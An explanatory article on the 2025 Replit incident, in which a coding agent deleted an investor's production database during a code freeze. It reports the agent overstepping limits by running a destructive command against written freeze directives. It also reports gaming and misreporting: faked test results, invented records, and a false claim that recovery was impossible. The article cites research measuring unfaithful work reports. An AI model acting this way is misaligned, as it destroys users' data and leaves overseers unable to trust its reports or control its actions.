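# The 2025 Replit database deletion and the question of whether coding agents lie about their errors

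## How a coding agent works and where its status reports come from

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent also invented data and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the database back. The story spread as one about an AI that lied.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and change databases. The model only generates text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions and passes the rest to the user, including status reports, which are statements about what the agent has done, what state the system is in, or what can still be done. Deleting a database and misreporting the deletion are separate failures, because an agent can describe a botched job accurately or a successful one wrongly. Whether "lying" is a fair word for the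 misreporting depends a good deal on where the reports come from.

### The agent loop

Coding agents from different companies run on much the same cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, the coding agent of OpenAI, where he is on the technical staff:

1. The harness, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, assembles a prompt. This holds standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions, the current folder, and finally the user's request.
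2. The model takes in the prompt and generates a response, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time.
3. The response is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command.
4. The harness appends the command's output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt.
5. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model generates a message for the user and no further tool call. Control then returns to the user.

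Such a message ends every turn. Bolin's example is a line telling the user that the agent has added the file they asked for. No step in the basic cycle compares the message with the files on disk. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop in the company's own agent, Claude Code, similarly stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. An agent can check its work first, and good ones often do, but a check requires another tool call, which the model may or may not generate.

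The model also keeps no private memory of the session. Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, including earlier tool calls, so everything the model can use to describe its past actions is in the prompt. This text is called the context, and its maximum length is the context window. When a session approaches the limit, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing it with something shorter. In Claude Code the replacement is a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A Claude Code agent can also hand a side task to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. Only the subagent's closing summary and some metadata come back, so the main agent describes that work without a first-hand record of it in its context.

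### What a status report rests on

A status report comes out of the same step as everything else the model writes. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, puts this in a formula. At each step *t* the agent's output is

(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = LLM(*C*ₜ)

where *r*ₜ is the reasoning text, *a*ₜ is the action, and *C*ₜ is the context, built from the user's instruction and the accumulated history of reasoning, actions and observations. The final report *R* is what the agent returns at the last step. There is no separate instrument that reads off what happened and prints it. The harness may well keep an exact log of every command, but the sentence "I ran the tests and they pass" is newly generated text, and the log does not constrain it.

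So a status report is accurate only if the relevant facts are in the context, or in what the model learned during training, and the model uses them. A report can be wrong because the agent never ran the command that would have revealed the facts, or because compaction removed them from the context. The training data may also be too old or too general. Even when the facts are in the context, the report may contradict them.

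*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a missing fact from a real session. A user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only when challenged, and found that it discarded every database instruction because each chunk of instructions began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it reported, but it had inferred the effect without testing it.

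Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not establish it, so an unfaithful claim could still be true. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a much smaller test with milder results. Fourteen combinations of model and harness worked on small code repositories that each contained a shortcut which looked like a finished job. In twelve runs, most combinations never once reported the job done after taking the shortcut. The results don't really conflict, because the small test counted one specific kind of misreport on short tasks, while Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim in a report.

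A false report matters more when the user doesn't look closely at the code. In vibe coding, the practice Lemkin was trying out, people describe what they want in ordinary language and do little review of the code the agent writes. They rely mostly on the agent's account of its work, which a professional programmer reading each change could check against the code.

### Databases, tests and rollback

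An application's database stores records in tables, and the columns of those tables make up much of the database's structure, or schema. The application's code and the schema have to match. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of about 20,000 developer sessions, includes a case in which a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it.

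Developers normally keep two databases so that errors of this kind don't reach customers. They build and test on the development database, which is a copy, while the production database holds the published application's live data. Replit now gives every app both, and its agent can edit only the development database. In July 2025 Lemkin's project used a single database for both purposes, which his team had never imagined, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from Lemkin's own company.

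A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a known input and checks the output against the expected answer. A pass shows that the code gives the right answer on that input. It is little evidence that the whole application works with real data, and no evidence that the production database is intact. An agent can therefore report passing tests truthfully and still be wrong when it adds that the feature works. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims, all from cases where the agent conceded the error. They found that 69.3% of the claims overstated success in some way, and that real edits and passing checks accompanied some of them.

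The usual remedy when something goes wrong is a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, or checkpoint. What a checkpoint contains varies between products. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described Replit's system in May 2025, two months before the deletion. It appeared on the blog of Neon, which then supplied Replit's databases. Each checkpoint covered both code and data. Neon kept a history of database changes, typically for up to seven days, and could create a branch, a version of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, without copying all the data. To roll back, Replit loaded the matching version of the code and replaced the current database with the branch. The agent's memory was also restored to that moment. Replit's quick-start guide at the time of the incident, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, likewise described a rollback as reverting database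 changes along with everything else.

Replit's rollback rules have since changed. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database. A separate point-in-time restore can return the production database to any second within a set window, which is seven days by default. Under Replit's older guidance, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback left out even the development database unless the user ticked a box. Claude Code's checkpoints cover only files, and Anthropic states that actions on databases can't be checkpointed.

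The statement "a rollback will not restore your database" is true of Claude Code and, today, of a production database on Replit, but it was false of Replit as the company's own guide described it in July 2025. General knowledge of databases is not enough to determine which case applies. The agent needs the current documentation in its context, or it needs to try the rollback. Training does not reliably supply this information either, because a model whose training data ended before May 2025 cannot have learned from that data about a feature launched that month. An agent without the documentation can still generate a fluent, confident answer about recovery, and the user cannot tell from the wording that the answer has no factual basis.

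### Requested and enforced freezes

A code freeze is a period in which nobody may make changes. A user can impose one on a coding agent in two quite different ways.

One way to restrict an agent is to type an instruction into the chat. The instruction joins the rest of the context in influencing what the model generates. According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin's side gave eleven separate warnings in capital letters while the agent kept changing code. Capital letters and repetition may make compliance more likely, but they don't remove the agent's ability to make the change. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says of the company's own product that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for things that absolutely must not happen. The model will follow a written rule most of the time, but it can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it opens contains text planted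 to mislead it.

The other way is to withhold permission to write. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules. The harness checks each tool call first against the rules that deny, then those that ask the user, then those that allow, and a deny rule always overrides the others. In planning mode, the agent can read files but not edit the source code. A team can also install a hook, a small script that inspects each tool call before it runs and blocks those that match a pattern.

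Enforcement also has weak and strong forms. Anthropic warns that rules that block commands by their wording are fragile, because the same action can be written in many ways. It also warns that a rule against editing a file does not stop a separate program that opens the file itself. Limits built into the resource are safer. Replit's agent now reads production data through a read replica, a continually updated copy that accepts no changes, so the live data will remain even if the model generates a command to delete every row. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe such limits as holding "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing".

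An enforced freeze also helps with status reports. When a hook blocks a command in Claude Code, the error message goes into the context, where the model can draw on it for what it writes next. A freeze given only as a typed instruction produces no such message, because a command that violates it still succeeds and its output looks like that of any permitted command.

### An invented example

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy 1,200 customer records from an old table into a new one. The agent runs a script to copy them, then a command that should list the new table's contents. The new table is empty and the command returns nothing, but the agent reports that the migration is complete and all 1,200 records are in the new table.

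At least three different histories could lie behind that message:

- The model misread the result. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and the model treated this blank as that kind of silence, although here it meant that there were no records.
- The model guessed. The listing command had timed out, so the context held no information about the new table at all. The model filled the gap with the sentence that usually follows a copying script, and took the number from the user's request.
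- The model had the correct result and reported otherwise. Its reasoning text, generated just before the message, notes that the table is empty and the copy failed. The message claims success anyway.

The user sees the same words in every case. A transcript of the session will usually show whether a result came back. It is less useful for telling a misreading from a knowing misreport, unless the model generated reasoning text that makes clear which one occurred.

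Real transcripts leave the same doubt. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records. In the build-from-scratch tasks, it counts six reports that the records contradicted. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished file gave the required output on both development cases, though the file differed from every version the model had run. That is close to guessing. In the other two, the agent contradicted feedback it had already received. For example, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was validated and that all citations resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. Guessing for lack of information doesn't explain that report, but either misreading the feedback or misreporting it could.

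For this reason, researchers who measure false reports tend to leave intent out of the definition. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, whatever the reason. *MCAIR* likewise treats a false completion report as a mismatch between the report and the record of the work, not as evidence of intentional deception.

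Three terms, defined roughly here, might describe a coding agent's false report. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and, on most accounts, intends the hearer to believe. Functional deception is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs because doing so serves some outcome, with or without conscious intent. Confabulation is a plausible but false account that fills a gap in knowledge, given without awareness that it is false.

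## July 2025: what the Replit agent did and said

Nearly all the public evidence about the deletion comes from Lemkin's posts on X while he was building his project and the screenshots he attached. The Stack pointed out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* describes the images as "what appeared to be screenshots" of his chat with the agent. A screenshot shows what the agent wrote but not what else was in its context at that moment, so it usually can't establish why the agent made a false statement.

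According to The Stack, Replit's agent used two Anthropic models in this project, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It is unclear which model generated each message.

Outlets also number the days differently. Lemkin headed his post of 18 July "Vibe Coding Day 9", according to the text in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, which makes 10 July the first day. TechTarget's count agrees. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts the deletion on day 9, while Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* puts it on day 8. Both counts are defensible, because Lemkin's day 9 post describes the deletion as the end of the previous day's work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) dates several posts a day later than the other accounts, perhaps because of time zones.

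### The first week, 10 to 17 July

Lemkin began on 10 July, according to *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a day-by-day digest of his posts published on a security company's blog. Gil dates the first post on X to 11 July. Lemkin's first prototype took a few hours. He then started a second project, a web app built around a database of business contacts, and gave himself about 30 days to get it working.

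In SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future*, which The Register dates to 12 July, Lemkin wrote that two and a half days and $200 of Replit credits had taken him 5% to 10% of the way. He liked that Replit tested its own work, "at least partially with some help from you". But Rebholz reports that by 12 July Lemkin was spending about 80% of his time checking the app, mainly by clicking around in it to find bugs. He didn't write code, so he dealt with the bugs by typing more prompts.

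The trouble started on Sunday 13 July. The app stopped working, and Lemkin kept having to fix the same faults. The agent added fake people to the database and, according to Rebholz, overwrote the app's database without asking. Gil's account of the first four days also mentions fake reports and a substitute algorithm. Gondola reproduces a PCMag caption quoting Lemkin's complaint about "a parallel, fake algo" that made it look as though the app was still working. Lemkin started calling the agent "Replie".

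On 14 July Lemkin found more invented data, called it lying, and worried that the agent would keep overwriting his code. The next day he began isolating each day's changes to protect his progress. On 16 July, Rebholz reports, the agent admitted that it had made up test results using hardcoded data (values written directly into the program) instead of the data the test needed. It also called itself "lazy and deceptive".

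Despite his complaints, Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had used, at least since childhood, in a post he labelled day 7. He had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days, and more than $200 in the last day alone. At that rate, he wrote, he would be paying about $8,000 a month, and he was "not even mad about it". The Register describes a change of mood the following day, but according to Rebholz's digest, he had complained about invented data several days earlier.

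On 17 July Lemkin posted that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He wrote that it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and, worst of all, had lied about a unit test. Some of this may have happened on 16 July, since at least one of his posts describes the previous day.

Jikguard's *Bad vibes* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article, reports that Lemkin asked Claude 4 for an explanation. The reply described the false results as "deliberate fabrication", not hallucination. The article says Claude 4 powered Replit, but it is unclear whether the reply came from the Replit agent with the session in its context. Lemkin seems to have also used Claude separately. In a post of 18 July, included in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he mentions trying a "new, rich prompt from Claude" on the agent. In a separate chat, Claude would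 have had access only to what he pasted in.

The agent also wrote an apology email at Lemkin's request and sent it to the Replit team. According to Jikguard's repost, Lemkin then tried and failed to roll back to good code, declared a code freeze, and went to bed.

### The deletion

Lemkin got up early on 17 July, keen to continue even though the agent kept ignoring his freezes. He wrote that by the end of the day he and the agent had rewritten core pages of the app and made them much better. "And then", his post continues, "it deleted our production database." According to Rebholz, Lemkin worked into the early hours of 18 July, so the deletion probably happened that night.

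According to LatestLY, the agent later said it had run `npm run db:push`. `npm run` starts a script defined in the project, and one named `db:push` usually changes a database's tables to match the structure described in the code. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reports the agent's explanation that the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones.

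The agent reported the loss of data on 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies. News reports took these numbers from its messages. SaaStr, which owned the data, repeated them in its own later account, including the plus sign, and didn't mention a separate count. The numbers are plausible, but they come from a status report by the agent, and Lemkin had been complaining about its reports all week.

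The freeze consisted of written instructions. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes a message in which the agent cited the directive "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" from replit.md, a project file, and another directive to show all proposed changes before making them. Nothing in the project prevented the command from running. When people asked Lemkin why he had let the agent near the production database, he answered that he hadn't given it permission and hadn't known it had any.

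Lemkin's best-known figure, eleven warnings in capital letters, is less clearly connected to the deletion than retellings suggest. The Register quotes him saying in a LinkedIn video that he told the agent eleven times "not to do this". It mentions the remark just after the fictional records, which he also discussed in the video, so "this" could mean inventing data. SaaStr's later account connects the eleven warnings to unauthorised code changes during freezes. CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* also connects the warnings to the freeze, but gives the number as at least a dozen. None of these accounts shows that Lemkin typed eleven warnings against touching the production database. He clearly told the agent many times not to make changes, however, and the directive in replit.md covered the database command even if the eleven warnings did not.

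### The rollback that worked

In its first quoted message about the loss, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked at his last login but "now the database appears empty". Lemkin posted that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted the database since his last session. He then asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it answered yes.

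When Lemkin asked whether a rollback was possible, the agent said that Replit's rollback did not support databases, that recovery was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed all database versions. In other messages, it said that the business's operations were "completely down" and that all personal data was permanently lost.

The rollback then worked, and Lemkin wrote "It turns out Replit was wrong" in a post that LatestLY's copy dates to 18 July and The Register to 19 July. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* reports that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, also reports that he recovered the data himself. A Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin may have used Replit's rollback feature, which would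 make both accounts loosely right.

According to SaaStr's account, the false information nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Nolan that if he had known then what he later learned, he would have challenged the agent and found that it was wrong. Some press coverage did not reflect the recovery. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback feature that could recover the project. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss".

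Lemkin resumed work almost immediately. On 18 July he posted that he couldn't get the agent to respect a freeze for more than "a chat or two", and that he was being much more careful with rollback points. According to The Register's account of 20 July, he concluded that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit. He added that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted this, in the first conversation of the day. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion the same day.

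### The six items of evidence

Six things that the agent wrote or made bear on whether it lied. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

1. Reports of working code and passing tests. The evidence is Lemkin's complaints of 17 and 18 July, together with the agent's reported admission that it had used hardcoded data. According to Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Lemkin discovered the problem when a batch process failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. Some of the reports were therefore probably false, or at least no guide to whether the app worked. But without the test code and its output an outsider can't tell what kind of falsehood was involved. The tests may have failed, or never run, while the agent reported a pass. Or they may have passed because the agent had written convenient values into them, in which case "the tests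 passed" was literally true and still misleading.

2. The apology email. Lemkin wrote that it was "full of half truths" and that the first version hid the worst facts. His word is the only evidence that it was misleading, and his complaint is mainly about what the email left out. Tom's Hardware places the email on day 8, before Lemkin discovered the deletion. If that is right, the missing facts concerned the invented data and the tests, and the email was not an apology for deleting the database, although a reader of some news stories could easily take it for one.

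3. The 4,000 fictional records. it-daily's *Thousands of data records deleted* quotes Lemkin from a podcast: "No one in this database of 4,000 people existed". He had worked with the contact data and was well placed to know, though this too rests on his word. The records were fictional, but that doesn't make them a false report. Developers routinely use made-up people to see whether an app works. In Lemkin's single database any such records would have landed among the live data, and Gil reports that fake entries did overwrite real ones. The records were deceptive if the agent presented them as real people. Lemkin maintained that the agent had "lied on purpose", but the wording it used about the records is not in the coverage.

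4. The "yes". PC Gamer quotes the reply as "Yes. I deleted the entire database without permission", followed by a reference to the active freeze. It was true, at least in substance. The reply would be weak evidence alone, because it repeats Lemkin's leading question almost word for word, and an agent can agree with a false accusation. Masad's statement of 20 July supplies the confirmation: the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". PCMag's version of the reply has "codebase" where other outlets have "database", but Masad's statement was about the database.

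5. The claim that all database versions were destroyed. The agent made this claim together with the claim that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both were false, and this is the best-documented falsehood of the six. The rollback restored the data, Replit's own guide described rollbacks as covering database changes, and Masad said the company had backups. He attributed the error to the agent's lack of access to internal documentation. The false claim made the damage look worse than it was, which is an odd result if the agent was trying to hide what it had done.

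6. The "panicked" account. The agent listed its actions under the heading "how this happened": it had seen empty database queries, panicked instead of thinking, ignored the directive, and run a destructive command without asking. When Lemkin asked it to rate the severity out of 100, it answered "Severity: 95/100" and called its behaviour an extreme violation of trust, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. The part about the command fits Masad's confirmation. The agent also claimed to have destroyed "months" of work. Lemkin had been building for about nine days, although the executive records may have taken months to compile. The score is a rating, so there is nothing to check it against. Nor can a screenshot show whether "panicked" describes anything that happened in the model. Later incidents offer better evidence on how far to trust such accounts.

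The agent said its queries came back empty before it ran the destructive command, but its account doesn't explain why. Either some of the data was already missing, or the queries failed to find data that was still there. In the second case, the agent misread a failed lookup and then caused the loss it thought it had found. Logs of the queries would show which happened.

### Did the fictional records hide the deletion?

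SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the agent tried to cover up the deletion by fabricating reports and user data. The OECD summary is similar. Geeks Around Globe goes further by placing the 4,000 fake users after the deletion in its timeline, but it quotes no post or message that supports this order.

The dated evidence, however, places the fake data before Lemkin discovered the deletion. According to Rebholz, the agent was adding fake people on 13 July. Gil writes that it had invented people and overwritten real data by day four. On 17 July, Lemkin posted about the agent covering up bugs with fake data.

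The cover-up version also doesn't fit what Lemkin found. If the agent had filled the database with invented people to hide the loss, the database would have looked full, but the agent told him it appeared empty.

The 4,000 records are harder to date. Lemkin gives that number in his LinkedIn video and his podcast interview, but Rebholz and Gil give no number for the fake people they describe. In the video, Lemkin mentions a weekend of work, and it-daily cites him as saying that the agent overwrote code on its own authority over the weekend. The weekend of 12 and 13 July matches Rebholz's dates, so the 4,000 records probably are, or include, the fake people from then. In the video, Lemkin could also have meant the following weekend, after the deletion.

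The agent was therefore inventing people days before it deleted the database, and there is no good evidence that it invented any to hide the deletion. Lemkin thought the made-up records covered up bugs, whereas Rebholz describes the agent as adding them to help resolve issues. Both descriptions fit, because an app with no data to display can look broken, and made-up records can make it look fixed.

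### Did the agent deny or conceal the deletion?

Lemkin wrote on 18 July that the agent "hid and lied about it", and SaaStr later wrote that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. Athrappully's headline mentions a denial, but the messages he quotes are all admissions. PC Gamer and Tom's Hardware don't quote a denial either. In the exchange they describe, the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin confronted it.

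The message before that question is the best evidence for concealment. After reporting that the database was empty, the agent wrote that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". This was literally true, but it left out the most important fact, that the agent's own command had cleared the data. The sentence would be evasive if it came from a person who remembered running the command.

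Whether the agent was evasive here depends on what it had in its context. If the context still held the command and its output, the agent either failed to connect them with the empty tables or left them out of its answer. If the harness had compacted that part of the session, or Lemkin had opened a new one, the agent may have been inferring a cause from little more than an empty database. When Lemkin pressed it, it could then have found the command in a log or file, or merely agreed with his accusation.

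The accounts of how Lemkin found out don't settle this. The agent's reference to his last login suggests a break between sessions, and the Fast Company article describes him returning to the project to find the records gone. But 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a passage from the agent's admission in which he objects immediately, but too late: "You immediately said "No" "Stop"". If he interrupted the agent as it ran the command, the command was probably still in its context soon afterwards, and the line about "something" clearing the data looks much worse. That passage is the agent's reconstruction, though, and may be wrong. Lemkin's post about the failed batch process gives another account of the discovery, which is compatible with a break between sessions.

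The agent's test reports could also have concealed the deletion. In the thread about the deletion, Lemkin wrote that the agent "lied again in our unit tests, claiming they passed", but he does not say in the quoted part of the post when the tests ran. If the agent reported passing tests after it had emptied the database, it falsely reassured him and delayed the discovery. Reports from earlier in the week would have hidden nothing about the deletion and would belong with the other complaints about testing.

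No denial is on record, but in at least one message the agent described the loss without naming its cause. Calling this concealment requires knowing whether the `db:push` command was in the agent's context when it wrote the message, which only the full session record could show.

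## How the story became "the AI lied"

On 17 July, the day before he posted about the deletion, Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He was complaining about bugs, invented data and a unit test. His posts of 18 July were about the deletion, and one, which Gil quotes, added: "Possibly worse, it hid and lied about it." He had accused the agent first of using fake data to cover up bugs, and then of hiding the deletion. Much of the coverage merged these accusations into one story, in which the agent deleted the database and then faked data to hide what it had done.

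The name "Replit" added to the confusion because Lemkin usually wrote it when he meant the agent, and some reporters did the same. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns nightmare* both write that Replit "admitted" a catastrophic error in judgment, though those words came from the agent, not the company.

### "It lied on purpose"

Lemkin's most serious accusation was that the agent had "lied on purpose", which it-daily reports, apparently from a podcast interview. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) has a longer version from a LinkedIn video. In it, Lemkin says that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours the previous week and that the AI had been lying to him all weekend, then adds, "It finally admitted it lied on purpose."

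The podcast was probably 20VC, a venture-capital show on which Lemkin appears. A SaaStr recap of one episode has "80 hours of vibe coding" in its title, and 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025) dates what looks like the same episode to 17 July. The LinkedIn video may be a clip from it. If so, Lemkin made the remark before he posted about the deletion, and he was referring to lies about made-up people and test results.

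One line in the recap, that the AI "lied" and deleted Lemkin's entire database, complicates this. It could refer to 13 July, when the agent overwrote the app's database according to Rebholz's digest, or SaaStr may have written the recap after the bigger loss. The recap's other details fit the earlier date. Lemkin complains that he spent $600 in six days to get 10% of the way, which fits a project begun on 10 July.

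The words "finally admitted" matter more than the date because they show that Lemkin was passing on a confession. He couldn't see the model's intentions, and in the longer quotation he doesn't claim to. it-daily's version leaves the confession out, so the claim that the agent lied on purpose reads as his own finding. He may have been thinking of the agent's description of itself as "lazy and deceptive", or of the reply from Claude 4 that called the false results "deliberate fabrication". Either way, the evidence for that claim is another statement by a model whose statements he had just spent a week disputing.

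### Six headlines against the record

Cybernews dates its first report to the afternoon of Monday 21 July. In its update log, it describes that report as covering claims that the AI "misled" Lemkin, while the headline is about the AI telling lies "to cover its tracks". Masad had replied on X on 20 July, but Cybernews did not add his response until 22 July.

Other outlets ran similar headlines, including NDTV's *AI Tool Deletes Startup's Code, Then Covers It Up. CEO Issues Apology* and Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it*. The table lists six headlines or openings alongside the agent's known messages.

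| Outlet | Wording | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | The agent "apparently tried to cover up its misdemeanors" and "lied" | It made false statements. No evidence shows an attempt to cover up the deletion with invented data. |
| The Register | "faked data, told fibs galore" | The agent invented records and was wrong about recovery. "Fibs" implies that it knew better, which nobody has shown. |
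| Cybernews | "lies to cover its tracks" | Lemkin said this about bugs. For the deletion, the only support is the evasive message that "something happened". |
| Athrappully | "Then Denies It" | The agent denied that a rollback would work. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, it said yes. |
| NDTV | "Then Covers It Up"; the tool "falsely indicated that nothing was wrong" | The agent did give false reassurance, but apparently before the deletion. It deleted data, not a code base. |
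| Analytics India Magazine | "Lies About it" | The agent made a false statement about recovery, but admitted the deletion itself. |

NDTV's "nothing was wrong" may come from a report on system performance in which the agent falsely stated that almost all systems were working. heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes this report among the problems that led up to the deletion, so the false statement probably wasn't an attempt to hide the deletion.

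None of the six headlines mentions the agent's claim about recovery, although it is the best-documented falsehood in the case. This is probably because an error about a product feature makes a less interesting headline than a cover-up.

Several outlets took their headlines from the agent's admission instead. PC Gamer used "I destroyed months of your work in seconds", and Nolan's headline has the tool apologising for a "catastrophic failure on my part". Both quotations are accurate, but a more technical explanation in the same admission got less attention. In the version that 80 Level quotes, the agent adds that it thought the command would be "safe" because Drizzle, the project's database toolkit, had reported "No changes detected". heise's quotation from the same message stops just before this.

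The omission makes the agent sound reckless rather than mistaken. Readers hear that it panicked and wiped a database, but not that it ran the command after reading a reassuring message from its tools. The Drizzle explanation might be as unreliable as the claim of panic, since both come from the agent, but Replit could check only the Drizzle explanation against the session log.

### How retellings changed the facts

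Retellings first changed the order of events. TechSpot gets the order roughly right, reporting that the agent concealed bugs, generated fake data and misreported unit tests, and that the situation then escalated until it deleted the database. CPO Magazine keeps that order too. Cybernews' headline lists the deletion, then the invented people, then the lies, and readers will naturally take the list as a sequence. SFist and the summary in the OECD monitor go further and state outright that the agent fabricated data to hide the deletion.

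These pieces don't necessarily derive from one another, and SFist credits SFGate for its account. Writers summarizing nine days of posts in a sentence or two could easily have made the same mistake independently. Lemkin's posts made the mistake easier to make, because he had written both that the agent covered things up with fake data and that it hid the deletion.

News outlets also changed the description of the invented people. Cybernews turned Lemkin's 4,000 fictional people into 4,000 "users", and CPO Magazine put "Fake Accounts" in its headline, which suggests that the agent had been signing up imaginary customers. The Economic Times wrote "over 4,000 fake users" in an opening sentence so close to Cybernews' that one outlet probably reworked the other's copy, or both reworked the same source. The two reports therefore don't independently confirm the number.

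The most consequential error was the claim that the data could not be recovered. Hackaday wrote that "Everything was lost". CPO Magazine wrote that the AI had "irrevocably" deleted all of Lemkin's work, and never mentioned the rollback. Athrappully wrote that Lemkin had no ability to roll back the changes, then a few lines later quoted Masad saying that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. Analytics India Magazine, in a list of takeaways drafted with AI, wrote that the agent deleted the database without a rollback option.

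Timing probably explains much of this. Lemkin posted the agent's statement that recovery was impossible a day before he posted that the rollback had worked, so anyone writing from the first posts alone would have missed the correction. As a result, several publications repeated the agent's false statement as fact, in some cases after Lemkin and Replit had both contradicted it. Nobody would say that Hackaday lied about the rollback, because its writer trusted a confident statement and repeated it.

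A few accounts instead played down the loss. Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom* called it apparently an isolated incident in which "no actual user data was harmed". A Fast Company article, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, said that it was "not a catastrophic software failure", contradicting the agent's own description. Lemkin himself took a middle position, according to heise. He said that the agent had deleted real data, but from a demo app, and that he had lost around 100 hours of work. That seems about right, though he got the data back.

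### What Lemkin came to mean by "lie"

Lemkin used the word "lied" less literally after the rollback worked. In a post quoted by 80 Level, he first wrote, without quotation marks around the word, that Replit had gone rogue again and lied. A few sentences later he asked, "Why did Replit 'lie'?" He then asked why it didn't know how the rollback feature worked. If the agent didn't know how rollbacks worked, it was wrong about them but not necessarily lying.

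SaaStr's account of the incident has the same tension. It puts "lied" in quotation marks, but states without them that the agent "attempted to conceal" the deletion. The only example under the heading "AI Deception and Hallucination" is the claim about recovery. The article then lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation as a separate problem, yet welcomes the company's decision to provide that access because it "directly addresses the deception issue". Access to documentation would help an agent that lacked knowledge, but would do little about one that knew the truth and withheld it.

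Over the following days, Lemkin went from criticizing Replit's agent to criticizing AI in general. On 22 July, in a post that SFist reproduces, he wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design". In Nolan's article the next day, Lemkin said that all AIs "lie" and that this was "as much a feature as a bug". He returned to the podcast on 24 July, and 20VC's *How Do All Providers Deal with Anthropic Dependency Risk* (2025) lists a segment called "Why Claude Lies To You and Cannot Be Trusted".

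A recap of that episode on SaaStr gives his theory that Claude, the Anthropic model behind the agent, is a "heat-seeking missile to make you happy". In his account, it tries the first time it is asked for something, begins to cheat the second time, and makes things up after a third request. He advised opening a new window and starting a fresh agent at that point. The recap says that Anthropic's own papers document this behaviour, but doesn't name any. The three-step rule looks like an impression from ten days of heavy use, and nothing suggests that anyone measured it.

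He also corrected his own wording. Claude lies, he said, "Or more accurately, it speaks truthfully about facts … it has made up." This differs from the accusation on LinkedIn, because a system that reports faithfully on a false picture of the world is unreliable but isn't saying one thing while holding another to be true. Yet the same recap quotes Lemkin warning that an agent will lie about why it changed a database, hide the change, and "use passive voice like it did with me". He was probably thinking of the message that "something happened" to clear the data. Both views can be true, because the agent may have made up its answer about rollbacks and still been evasive about its own command in a different message.

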